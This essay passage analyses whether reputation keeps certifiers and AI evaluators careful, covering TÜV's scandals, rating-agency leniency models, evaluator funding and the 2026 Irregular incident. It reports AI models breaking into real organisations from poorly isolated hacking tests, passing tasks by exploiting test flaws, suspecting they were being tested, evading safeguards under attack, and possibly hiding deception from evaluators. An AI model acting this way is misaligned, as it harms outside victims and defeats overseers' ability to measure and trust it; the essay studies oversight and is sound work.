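TÜV Rheinland has always said that it followed the rules and that PIP deceived it too. The European court's ruling supports the first part of that defence, because it confirmed that the law did not generally require the checks that would have exposed PIP. But a certifier that cared about its reputation could have done more than the law required, such as comparing PIP's purchases of medical gel with the number of implants it made, which would probably have cost very little.

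Damages, unlike the loss of a reputation, can grow with the number of victims. The €60 million award was about 3% of TÜV Rheinland's annual revenue at the time. If all 400,000 women had received €3,000 each, the total would have been €1.2 billion, well over half of that revenue.

### Did their clients leave?

Both groups kept growing. The table gives approximate figures for each group from the year its scandal began, or the year before, and from several years later. The last column shows revenue growth over the same period at Bureau Veritas, a large French competitor.

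| Group | Revenue | Staff | Revenue growth | Growth at Bureau Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV Rheinland, 2010 to 2018 | €1.3 billion to €2.0 billion | 14,000 to 20,000 | About 50% | About 60% |
| TÜV SÜD, 2018 to 2023 | €2.5 billion to €3.1 billion | 24,000 to 28,000 | About 25% | About 20% |

These totals rule out a collapse like Andersen's, but not a smaller loss of business. Either group might have grown faster without its scandal, and inspection companies often grow by buying other companies. A group with billions of euros in revenue could also lose most of its customers in one small field without visibly changing the total.

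TÜV SÜD did lose one line of business when a court banned it from issuing new certificates in Brazil, according to iG. The ban makes it hard to tell how many Brazilian clients would have left on their own. Some might have wanted a certifier with a better reputation, while others might have stayed because TÜV SÜD had been willing to sign.

Both groups still approve medical devices in the European Union. TÜV Rheinland kept that role even though its failure with PIP involved a medical device. Manufacturers had little reason to leave, since PIP had deceived TÜV Rheinland and the approvals of other devices remained valid. Switching to another notified body also takes time, and the new one might ask for more evidence.

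Regulators changed what certifiers must do instead of waiting for manufacturers to demand better checks. The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. Both are among the checks that the court in *Schmitt* said TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make.

### Why a large group can survive a local failure

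DeAngelo's argument that size makes an auditor careful depends on a scandal with one client mattering to the auditor's other clients. TÜV SÜD is best known in Germany for inspecting cars, and the collapse of a dam in Brazil gives a driver who needs an inspection certificate little reason to go elsewhere.

Suppose an inspection group is worth €2 billion, including a dam business worth €20 million, and would lose €2 million in contracts by refusing to certify a dam. If a scandal would destroy the whole group, certifying the dam is financially worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a scandal by less than 0.1 percentage points. If a scandal would destroy only the dam business, that limit rises to ten percentage points. The group's size therefore protects the public only to the extent that a scandal in one business damages the others.

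A large group can also send experts from headquarters to check a local office's work, and it has more money to compensate victims. But TÜV SÜD's defence in Munich is that qualified engineers in Brazil prepared the declarations and that the parent company wasn't involved. If the court accepts this, the parent company will have let the Brazilian office use its name without taking legal responsibility for what the office signed.

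The shared initials may weaken the punishment further. People who hear that "TÜV" approved a deadly dam or a fraudulent implant may not know which company was responsible, so some of the reputational damage falls on TÜV companies that were not involved.

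## Whose good opinion does an AI evaluator need?

TÜV SÜD depended on Vale for contracts. Organisations that test frontier AI models (the most capable ones) also depend on developers, because they can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. But some of these evaluators are funded by donors or taxpayers, who have their own reasons for wanting honest results.

### Who tests the models?

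Non-profits, companies and government institutes all test frontier models. METR, a non-profit, measures how well models complete long tasks on their own. Irregular sells security testing to developers. The British government's AI Security Institute exists to give governments evidence about how safe these systems are, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The table shows the usual arrangements, though individual contracts differ.

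| Type of evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who decides what to publish | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit | Mostly donors, sometimes also companies or governments | The developer | The evaluator, within any limits the developer sets | Researchers, policymakers and the developer |
| Company | The developer that hires it | The developer | Largely the developer, through the contract | The developer |
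| Government institute | Taxpayers | The developer | The institute, within any limits the developer sets | Governments |

Developers control evaluators' access in every case. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to confidential information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can therefore influence when testing happens, what it covers and what is published. Readers of a published evaluation often can't tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Several of the paper's many contributors work at METR and other evaluators, so this is partly a description of their own working conditions, although not every contributor endorses every claim.

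Refusing a developer's money doesn't remove these limits. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that evaluators whom developers invite but don't pay can still face restrictions on what they report. Researchers who test models without an invitation may lose their access or receive legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

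*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes minimum conditions that evaluators proposed for themselves through the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025. The conditions cover access to models, payment that depends on the result, and when an evaluator with a conflict of interest should step aside.

Few evaluators explain their finances in much detail. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, says it charges industry partners at least as much as a consultant would and spends any profit mainly on public research. It promises to disclose sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. Its diversified investment portfolio includes semiconductor and AI shares, so it gains a little when the companies it studies do well.

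### What 75 system cards reveal about funding

When a developer releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards to the organisation responsible and then to its funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, meaning the developer tested its own model. The other 32%, about 166 evaluations, averaged slightly more than two per card.

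The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Most of their funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. This funding is significantly more concentrated than if funders had chosen evaluators at random.

A count like this gives a quick standard test the same weight as weeks of expert attacks on a model, so the 68% doesn't measure how much of the important work developers did themselves. The developer also writes the card and decides which evaluations to mention. Outsiders publish a lot of work elsewhere. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 248 outside sources on subjects such as bias and privacy, along with 186 reports by developers, and found the developers' coverage sparse. Outsiders can study many of those subjects using a public model, but they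 need the developer's help to look for dangerous abilities before release.

The study covers only funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so developers may pay for more of the outside testing than it shows. But a payment doesn't show that an evaluator changed its findings. Concentrated funding could even help reputation work, because one large donor that reads evaluations closely can punish careless work more easily than thousands of scattered readers can. But if that donor overlooks a problem, several evaluators may have no reason to look for it.

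### Strict in public, lenient in private

An auditor can want different reputations with different people. Frenkel's *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (2015) models a credit rating agency that wants investors to think its ratings are credible and issuers to think it is lenient. Frenkel calls this a double reputation and finds that it can lead agencies to inflate ratings in markets with few issuers.

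Both reputations can survive because the two audiences have different information. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) describes a model by Frenkel in which the agency deals repeatedly with the same issuer, which can learn things about the agency that investors don't know. By giving a high rating to a product the issuer knows is weak, the agency shows the issuer that it is generous. Investors learn this only if the product fails.

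The advertisement is worth more when each client brings a lot of business. Suppose an agency makes $10 million a year from 100 ratings. At an interest rate of 10%, its reputation is worth $100 million. As in the earlier rare-failure example, one lenient rating has a one-in-2,500 chance of destroying that reputation, so its expected cost is $40,000. Suppose the lenient rating also makes the client ten percentage points more likely to stay for another year.

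With 100 equal clients, each is worth $100,000 a year, so leniency gains the agency only $10,000 and isn't worthwhile. With four clients, each is worth $2.5 million, and the same lenient rating gains $250,000. The agency's total income, reputation and chance of exposure are the same in both cases. This example is much simpler than a full model, in which investors might realise what was happening and trust the ratings less.

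Frenkel believes his model can explain why agencies inflated ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs in particular, since those securities had few issuers. But they were also new, which is Hunt's explanation, and they brought in a growing share of the agencies' income, which is Mathis and colleagues' explanation. All three explanations predict lax ratings in the same market, so we can't tell from the crisis which factor mattered most.

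Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. An evaluator that earned a third of its income from each of three developers could not easily afford to lose one, whereas DeAngelo's large audit firm could afford to lose any one of its clients. A developer can also judge well how strict an evaluator is, because it runs most of the tests on its own models and can compare the evaluator's findings with what it already knows. The public sees only the published report.

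### Can an evaluator be too accurate?

Bouvard and Levy show that a certifier can lose business by being too accurate, even if its clients have no private information. In their model, a good product is worth 1 to buyers and a bad one is worth nothing. The certifier approves every good product, but mistakenly approves a bad one with probability q. Applying costs sellers φ, whatever the outcome, and nobody buys a product without approval.

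The price P that buyers pay for an approved product depends on how likely the product is to be good. A bad seller is approved with probability q, so applying earns it qP on average and costs φ. Each additional bad applicant lowers P, so bad sellers keep applying until P = φ/q, when they no longer gain from it. A good seller always passes and earns P − φ, so it applies if that is more than the product is worth to the seller itself.

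Write x for P − φ, which equals φ(1 − q)/q, and F(x) for the share of good sellers who value their own product at less than x. The certifier charges a fixed fee, so its profit rises and falls with the number of applicants, which is proportional to

(1 − x) · F(x).

A stricter certifier has a lower q and therefore a higher x. The higher x raises F(x), because more good sellers apply, but lowers (1 − x), because bad sellers make up a smaller share of the applicants. So profit can peak at a moderate level of accuracy.

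Suppose 400 of 1,000 sellers have good products and applying costs 0.2. The good sellers value their own products at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Bad products the certifier approves | Price of an approved product | Good sellers who apply | Bad sellers who apply | Total applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33 | 53 | 178 | 231 |
| 29% | 0.70 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| 22% | 0.91 | 284 | 129 | 413 |

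A certifier that approves 60% of bad products has a nearly worthless seal, so sellers of good and bad products both gain when it first raises its standards. But when the share of bad products it approves falls from 29% to 22%, it gains 84 good applicants and loses 171 bad ones. That would help the public but cut the certifier's earnings by 17%.

A certifier with a reputation for great accuracy therefore has a reason to do worse work, so that future clients with something to hide will expect a chance of passing. In the model of Mathis and colleagues, a rating agency risks a reputation it wants to keep in order to make money now. Bouvard and Levy's certifier is paid in advance and gains nothing immediately from a favourable result. It lowers its standards because it wants a reputation for being less strict.

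In 2008, the three large rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge their fees upfront, and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions also cover pay that depends on the result. Such rules can remove the immediate reward for a favourable report, but the evaluator may still want the developer to hire it again.

Competition can make certifiers more accurate or more lenient, depending on whether sellers can use more than one. If each seller can use only one, good sellers choose the most accurate certifier, and bad sellers follow because they want buyers to mistake them for good ones. This gives certifiers more reason to be accurate. If sellers apply to several certifiers at once, the certifiers share clients, and a strict one makes bad sellers more afraid to apply at all, which gives the others more reason to be lenient. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* says only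 that competition may increase leniency in this way, although this was presented as a general result in the 2013 working paper version.

AI developers often use several evaluators for the same model, which resembles the harmful case. The comparison isn't exact, because developers can sell a model without outside approval, so a developer with a safe model gains less from a strict evaluator than a good seller does in Bouvard and Levy's model. Evaluators also tend to publish measurements instead of a pass or fail, which gives expert readers more to check. But an evaluator that relies on developers' invitations has to attract those who are nervous about what it might find.

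### What developers say they want

An AI evaluator can be lenient without writing anything false, because the result depends on how hard it pushes the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from AISI's tests of hacking ability. When AISI let models process 100 million tokens (small units of text) instead of 10 million, their performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. An evaluator that stopped at 10 million would have reported a true but much more reassuring figure.

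Results also depend on the evaluator's judgement. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tests by exploiting flaws in them, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about six hours. METR explained the adjustment, but if an evaluator gave only the final number, outsiders would find it hard to tell a lenient judgement from a reasonable one.

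In the playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to be demanding. It counts a test as failed if it misses a dangerous ability it could have drawn out, and it asks evaluators to report when a model's performance was still improving as testing stopped. It wants its models tested through Codex, its own coding tool, at a minimum, because a simpler setup may hide what a model can do. Since GPT-5, it has also given METR and Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, access to records of its models' intermediate reasoning.

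OpenAI also publicises findings that make its models look less safe. AISI found one attack method that made GPT-5.5 produce forbidden hacking material for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score could stop its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of cases its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected it was being tested. A developer that wanted only flattering evaluations would have little reason to publicise either result.

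Still, a high score on an ability test can be good advertising as well as a warning, so OpenAI may have more to lose from strict tests of its safeguards. For those tests, it cautions that giving attackers too large a budget can exaggerate a problem. That is true, but it also gives a developer grounds to dispute an unwelcome result. OpenAI wants detailed reports, but it doesn't propose giving evaluators the right to publish them over a developer's objection.

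*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sets out a more limited role for outside evaluators. They can confirm a developer's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. They should complement internal work without replacing it, receive only the information they need, and show that they can keep it secure. The developer chooses when to involve them and how deeply.

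The Forum also says it wants reviewers to exercise independent judgement, for example by noticing when a developer treats a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But an evaluator that helps a developer design tests and later confirms the developer's conclusions has the same kind of conflict of interest as an auditor that also sells consulting. The Forum leaves two important questions for future work: how to fund outside evaluation sustainably and how to share findings while protecting commercial secrets.

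Developers haven't always committed to using outside evaluators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy, which says it would work with outsiders if it thought a release needed deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The assessment gave OpenAI 25% for its commitments to have outsiders repeat its tests. Under a policy like this, an evaluator needs the developer to want to use it again.

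### Why the public's opinion may count for more

Donors are the most obvious reason to expect AI evaluators to be stricter than rating agencies. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, has invited proposals for work on testing AI capabilities. It explains that some safety plans, such as a developer's promise to pause training if a model becomes too dangerous, depend on accurate tests. A donor that supports evaluation for this reason gains nothing from a lenient result, unlike a bond issuer that pays for a rating.

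Suppose donors provide nine-tenths of the $10 million in the earlier example and four developers split the rest equally. Each developer then pays the evaluator $250,000 a year. If a lenient evaluation makes a developer ten percentage points more likely to stay, the evaluator's expected gain is $25,000. This is less than the expected cost of $40,000, so the evaluator no longer profits from leniency.

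But donors support evaluators partly because developers give them access. If losing one developer's cooperation made donors withdraw a quarter of their money, that developer would again be worth $2.5 million a year to the evaluator, which would again gain $250,000 from leniency. An evaluator can therefore depend heavily on developers even if they pay it very little. This is the weakest point in the argument from philanthropy. It also applies to government institutes, which have less to tell their ministers if developers stop giving them access.

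People who work for evaluators may also care about more than money. Some probably joined because they fear what AI could do, and they would work carefully even if nobody ever found out. They resemble the principled auditors in Cripps and colleagues' model.

The proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing* offer some support for this. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms that would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. They also want a search for ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they check. Such rules would limit the income and careers of some of the people proposing them. However, supporters give up little until someone enforces the rules, and, as the call for waiting periods implies, an evaluator's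 staff may hope to work for a developer one day.

Strong beliefs can also distort results. Donors and staff who worry about catastrophe might reward an evaluator for alarming findings, so it could earn a reputation with them for strictness instead of accuracy. It would then be less likely to miss a real danger, but developers and governments might stop believing its warnings.

Developers gain little from a favourable report by an evaluator that nobody trusts. In September 2026, after public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. If developers want to reassure a sceptical public, they have reason to choose evaluators the public respects, and those evaluators have a reputation worth protecting.

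Working inside a company could make evaluators both better informed and more dependent. Most outside evaluators have never had access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), so they have struggled to judge developers' internal safeguards. But embedded evaluators work beside the people they check, as Andersen's team did at Enron, and may find it harder to criticise them. *Key Institutional Considerations* reports that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the new evaluators' independence.

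The public must also be able to tell which evaluators deserve its respect. Lama Ahmad, who managed outside testing at OpenAI, told a workshop in October 2024 that there was no clear framework for knowing which evaluators to trust on which subjects (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). Without such a framework, a lenient evaluator can benefit from the reputation of strict ones, and a developer can claim independent testing without choosing the most demanding tester.

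Regulators could become more attentive readers than the general public. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also mentions outside evaluation. If regulators read the reports critically, evaluators will have a powerful audience that wants them to be strict. If regulators check only that somebody signed, developers will have a reason to look for an easy auditor, just as Vale did when it needed a certificate for its dam.

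## What happened when an AI evaluator's failure became public in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that Irregular had made a serious mistake while testing how well AI models could hack. Its test environments should have had no connection to the internet, but some did. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used the connection to break into the systems of real organisations.

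Nobody disputed that Irregular had run the tests, and its clients were apparently free to drop it. In that respect, the case is a cleaner test of reputation than Andersen's collapse, where a criminal charge gave clients a separate reason to leave.

### One fault, four developers

In each test, a model had to find hidden information by breaking into another machine on a simulated network. Fortune (2026) describes this exercise, called capture the flag, as a standard way for developers to measure hacking ability. The models were told that they had no internet access. Some of the fictional targets shared a name with a real company, so a model searching for its target could find the real company and attack it instead, often by simple methods such as exploiting weak passwords.

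The dates below come from the developers' statements, Bloomberg's reporting, and *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April and May | The breaches take place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a separate incident in which its models escaped a test environment |
| Week of 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its own records, finds the problem and alerts Irregular |
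| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI; it says it told all the affected developers in late July |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations |
| Early August | OpenAI discloses a breach of a website, and Meta a breach of an outside service |
| August | Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, publishes an 11,000-word post |
| 18 September | News breaks that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems |
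| 3 November | Lahav blames human error and time pressure |

The earliest breach went unnoticed for about three months. According to Security Affairs' *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the fault until Anthropic began its review. Anthropic began the review only because of OpenAI's separate incident, and it checked more than 141,000 test runs, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports.

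A small spot check would probably have missed the breaches. If they had left traces in ten of those 141,000 runs, someone who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 7% chance of finding one of the ten.

### What Irregular told the public

In early August, a journalist asked Irregular whether the fault had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and gave no further details (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). If Irregular did tell all the affected developers in late July, it already knew that Google was affected, but the public didn't find out for another six weeks.

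Irregular may have had no choice, since a developer's contract with an evaluator often controls what the evaluator can publish. But the delay meant that anyone judging Irregular in August had incomplete evidence. At most, they could have guessed the rest from Irregular's website, which listed Google as a customer, as ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* pointed out.

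Irregular also played down the breaches, saying they did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action". Martin notes that this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that one of its models had gone to "extensive lengths" to carry out an attack.

Bloomberg reported that Lahav's August post discussed the future of AI security but not the specifics of what had gone wrong. At a conference in London on 3 November, he explained briefly that human error and time pressure had kept staff from setting up the isolation controls as intended. He said the fix was "very straightforward" and that Irregular had made it the same day.

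Time pressure is an ordinary reason for lax work. The fault was easy to fix once somebody knew about it, and it need not have been hard to find. Globes reports that experts quoted by CNBC said monitoring the tests could have revealed the internet connection in time to stop them. So the threat to its reputation had not made Irregular take a fairly basic precaution. As with Andersen, though, we can't tell from one failure how many others that threat had prevented.

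### Did anyone leave?

OpenAI and Anthropic said in August that they would keep working with Irregular and that they supported its review of the incidents. Globes reported this, as did the Romanian business site StartupCafe in an article based on CNBC's coverage. Meta said at the time that it was still investigating. Neither Meta nor Google appears to have said publicly whether it would keep working with Irregular.

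Omer Nevo, Irregular's co-founder and technology chief, went further in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026), saying that no clients had left and that relationships with them had grown stronger. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and he gave the interview before the public knew about Google's breaches. He also said that Google and OpenAI had become clients, but Irregular was already working with OpenAI by September 2025, before the scandal.

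No client, investor or government body had publicly cut ties with Irregular by early December, but its business may have suffered anyway. A developer could suspend outside hacking tests for a few weeks, or move the riskiest ones in-house, and still truthfully say that it was working with Irregular.

Investors seemed to value Irregular more highly than before. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported on 23 September that Irregular was raising money from Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital at more than three times its 2025 valuation of $450 million. Its staff had grown from about 35 to 50. Globes said the terms could still change, and as of early December Irregular doesn't seem to have announced that the deal had closed.

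In the earlier example with frequent failures, careful work was profitable only if exposure would destroy at least a quarter of the auditor's reputational capital. A quarter of Irregular's 2025 valuation is about $112 million, well over the $80 million it raised in that round. No public information suggests a loss that large. However, any legal costs are still unknown, and neither Irregular nor the three developers Martin asked would say whether any victim was considering a lawsuit.

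The higher valuation is weak evidence that the scandal did no damage, because investors were eager to buy into AI security companies generally. One of them, Armadin, reached a valuation of more than $2.5 billion in October (Reuters, *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn*, 2026). *Method Security raises $140M at a $1.4B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in December that Thrive had also co-led a deal valuing another, Method Security, at $1.4 billion.

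If similar companies had quadrupled in value since September 2025, Irregular would have been worth $1.8 billion without the scandal, and a valuation of $1.5 billion would mean it had lost $300 million. Nobody has published a comparison that would show whether the scandal lowered Irregular's value, and one would be difficult to make because few companies do the same work. The breaches may also have increased demand for AI security by showing how dangerous the models could be, in which case Irregular gained from a problem it had helped to cause.

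A valuation of $1.5 billion would give Irregular more to lose next time. At a one-in-2,500 chance of losing everything, its expected loss would rise from $180,000 to $600,000. But its managers have also now seen a failure become world news without any client publicly leaving, which would make the threat of losing everything less frightening even as the company grew. Andersen's partners could have drawn a similar lesson from Waste Management.

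### Why clients might stay

Developers had few alternatives to Irregular, which StartupCafe describes as one of a small number of companies that specialise in advanced security tests of AI models. A replacement would need access to unreleased models and a way to keep them secure.

OpenAI reported that security monitoring at Britain's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July during an evaluation of OpenAI's models, and that the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. The institute did better than Irregular, which overlooked a fault for months, but a developer can't simply hire a government institute instead.

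The developers also shared the blame. Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. According to Globes, Irregular accepted some responsibility for the wrong network setting but said that its clients' software setup had contributed. A developer that dismissed Irregular would have invited questions about its own supervision of the tests. Constantin regards the affair as a failure of supplier management, which is a criticism of the developers as well as Irregular.

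Much of the public anger fell on the developers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported fierce criticism of AI companies' security practices and calls for regulation from lawmakers in both American parties. StartupCafe reported that a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. So many incidents became public together that the blogger Willison (2026) created a tag for accidental cyberattacks to keep track of them. Readers who remembered only that AI models had escaped may never have learned which company set up the tests.

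Clients may also have had good reasons to forgive Irregular. They knew more about the fault than the public did, and may have decided that Irregular had fixed it and would be more careful. The breaches showed that Irregular had failed to contain its tests, not that it had given developers inaccurate results, although a model that attacks the wrong target may also get a misleading score.

In the models of an evaluator with two audiences, developers reward leniency because it helps them. Irregular's mistake embarrassed its developer clients and hurt outsiders too, which should have made a penalty more likely. Yet no client publicly left, which suggests that developers would be even less likely to punish an evaluator for being too easy on them.

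It is too early to be sure that clients won't leave. EY lost no clients in Germany's main share indices until the second full year after Wirecard collapsed. Developers might likewise wait for their current contracts to end, especially if they first need to help another evaluator build capacity.

### A missed danger leaves fewer traces

Outsiders could trace the breaches to Irregular because the attacks left records on the victims' systems, which made it possible to check whether they had happened. Once Anthropic decided to check its own test records, it found that Claude had reached real organisations, and it disclosed three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

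Suppose Irregular had instead missed a model's dangerous capability. The records would show the model trying a task and failing, and they might look the same whether the model lacked the ability or the tester had given up too soon. No outside company would have found an intruder in its systems. The mistake would stay hidden until someone retested the model with a better method or a user discovered the capability.

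An evaluator worried about its reputation therefore has more reason to prevent breaches than to look harder for dangers. Suppose being blamed for either kind of failure would cost it $20 million. If outsiders trace 90% of breaches to the evaluator but only 1% of missed dangers, a breach costs it $18 million on average and a missed danger costs it $200,000. If a spare week of staff time were equally likely to prevent either failure, the evaluator would spend it on preventing breaches, even if the missed danger would do far more harm.

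Irregular responded to the scandal in part by planning a white paper on how to contain AI models and run hacking tests safely. Better containment is worth having, but it could make tests less informative. According to Bloomberg, Lahav and the AI Security Institute have both argued that the best way to test some models' hacking abilities may be to give them controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. An evaluator that fears another public breach might keep the models it tests offline and miss an ability that a more realistic test would have revealed.

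## Can reputation discipline AI evaluators if the failure comes once or never?

Anthropic discovered Irregular's mistake about three months after the earliest breach, when it reviewed its own test records. Many other mistakes an AI evaluator could make would take longer to discover, and the worst might leave nobody able to blame the evaluator.

### Which failures would anyone notice?

The table gives a rough idea of how soon each kind of failure would surface.

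| Failure | When it would probably surface | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong score | Weeks to months | Someone reruns the test or checks the calculation |
| A safeguard that breaks after release | Days to months | A user gets round it and tells others |
| An underestimated capability | Months to years | A better test, or a user who discovers the ability |
| A missed tendency to deceive | Perhaps never | The model deceives someone who finds out |
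| A terminal failure | Once, if ever | Everyone would notice, but no market would be left to respond |

Wrong scores are the easiest to catch. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time by fitting a curve to the model's results on about 230 tasks. In March 2026 it lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% after correcting a mistake that had made the curves too shallow, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

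In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test it built with OpenAI's funding. By June, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public, so most outsiders couldn't have found these errors.

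A broken safeguard can become known quickly because users start attacking a model as soon as it is released, but a criminal who found a weakness would have good reason to keep it secret. AISI's attack on GPT-5.5 showed how completely a safeguard can fail, although a tester found that weakness.

An underestimated capability is harder to spot and harder to blame on anyone. As AISI's hacking tests showed, an evaluator can understate an ability just by stopping too soon. Even careful estimates can be very imprecise. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a plausible range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A lax evaluator that reported half of METR's estimate could have said its figure was within the margin of error.

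METR narrowed the range a week later by adding more tasks. But *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The score also depends on which tasks are included. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours on the full set and about seven on the private tasks alone. METR published both figures, but an evaluator that wanted to please someone could have published only one.

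A tendency to deceive might never show up in a test, because a model that suspects it is being tested can behave well until the test is over. Apollo often saw signs of this suspicion in GPT-5.5. If an evaluator missed a tendency to deceive, its report would look the same as a report on an honest model.

A terminal failure is one so large that no working market remains to punish the evaluator. A catastrophe that killed most people would be terminal, but so would a smaller one that led governments to ban frontier AI or take over all testing. No such failure has happened, so nobody has experience of how evaluators behave when one is possible.

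### The sceptical argument

These differences lead to an argument against relying on reputation:

1. Reputation deters laxity only through failures that outsiders notice while the evaluator still has something to lose.
2. The gravest AI failures are rare, surface late or are terminal.
3. When failures are rare, a clean record proves little about how careful an evaluator has been.
4. Those who pay evaluators or give them access to models may prefer lenient ones.

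If all four are true, an evaluator that cares only about its reputation will do too little to prevent the worst failures. Even if it is honest, it could do excellent work on everything outsiders can check and neglect the rest.

The earlier condition for careful work assumed that a market would remain to punish the auditor. Write σ for the chance that the market survives the failure. An evaluator that cares only about its reputation then does careful work when

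s ≤ d · Δp · q · σ · V.

As before, s is the saving from laxity, d the discount for delay, Δp the added chance of a failure, q the chance of being blamed and V the reputational capital. The table shows how large V must be in the two earlier examples, where laxity saves $1 million and outsiders immediately trace four failures in five.

| Chance that the market survives (σ) | V needed if laxity adds 5 percentage points of risk | V needed if laxity adds 0.05 percentage points |
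|---|---|---|
| 100% | $25 million | $2.5 billion |
| 10% | $250 million | $25 billion |
| 1% | $2.5 billion | $250 billion |
| 0% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

As σ approaches zero, so does the right-hand side of the condition, however large V is. If a failure would certainly end the market, an evaluator has no reputational reason to spend even $1,000 on preventing the failure.

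The evaluator also has selfish reasons to be careful that don't depend on reputation. A terminal failure would destroy its business and might kill its staff, even if nobody could tell who had made the mistake. These reasons are weak in the rare-failure example, where laxity adds a one-in-2,000 chance of disaster. An evaluator with a $100 million business would spend up to $50,000 to avoid that added risk, and an employee who valued their own life at $10 million would pay up to $5,000.

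Reputation can still help prevent a terminal failure if the same work also prevents smaller ones. Suppose an extra month of testing costs $1 million, makes a terminal failure less likely, and lowers the chance of an ordinary failure by four percentage points. If four in five ordinary failures are traced to the evaluator, and each traced failure would destroy its $100 million reputation, the testing saves it an expected $3.2 million, so it does the testing. But if another $1 million test would prevent only terminal failures, the evaluator has no reputational reason to run it.

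The best replies to the sceptic therefore look for ways to judge evaluators before a terminal failure happens, when σ doesn't matter.

### Do frequent incidents give the market enough to judge?

AI incidents are no longer rare. The breaches of 2026 gave the public evidence of how well Irregular had isolated its tests, and corrections like METR's and Epoch's give readers more evidence of how careful evaluators are. If evaluators that make small mistakes also tend to make large ones, this evidence can shape their reputations before a catastrophe happens.

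METR accepted part of this reasoning when it found its own error. It wrote that one clear mistake naturally raises concern about others, and checked many of its other assumptions. Most reasonable alternatives to those assumptions lowered its recent estimates further, though the estimates generally stayed within the wide margins of error it had already published. In this case, a small error helped show where other problems might be.

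But it was a guide to problems in the same statistical model. Readers can learn little from a curve-fitting mistake about whether METR would notice a model that was deliberately underperforming. If clients punished evaluators for corrections, evaluators would also have less reason to look for their own errors.

The known incidents may also be an incomplete sample. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who argue for licensed outside verifiers in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, say the public knows about the summer's breaches only because the developers chose to disclose them. That claim is slightly overstated, since they also say that Hugging Face, one of the victims, noticed suspicious activity itself. Their point is stronger for failures with no outside victim, such as an underestimated capability.

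Somebody also has to do the work of judging evaluators. In *Reputation Failure*, Arbel (2024) describes information about reputation as a public good, which people can benefit from without helping to produce it, and asks why anyone would rationally supply it. A developer that spent weeks checking an evaluator's methods and published the results would be doing all the work while its competitors shared the benefit.

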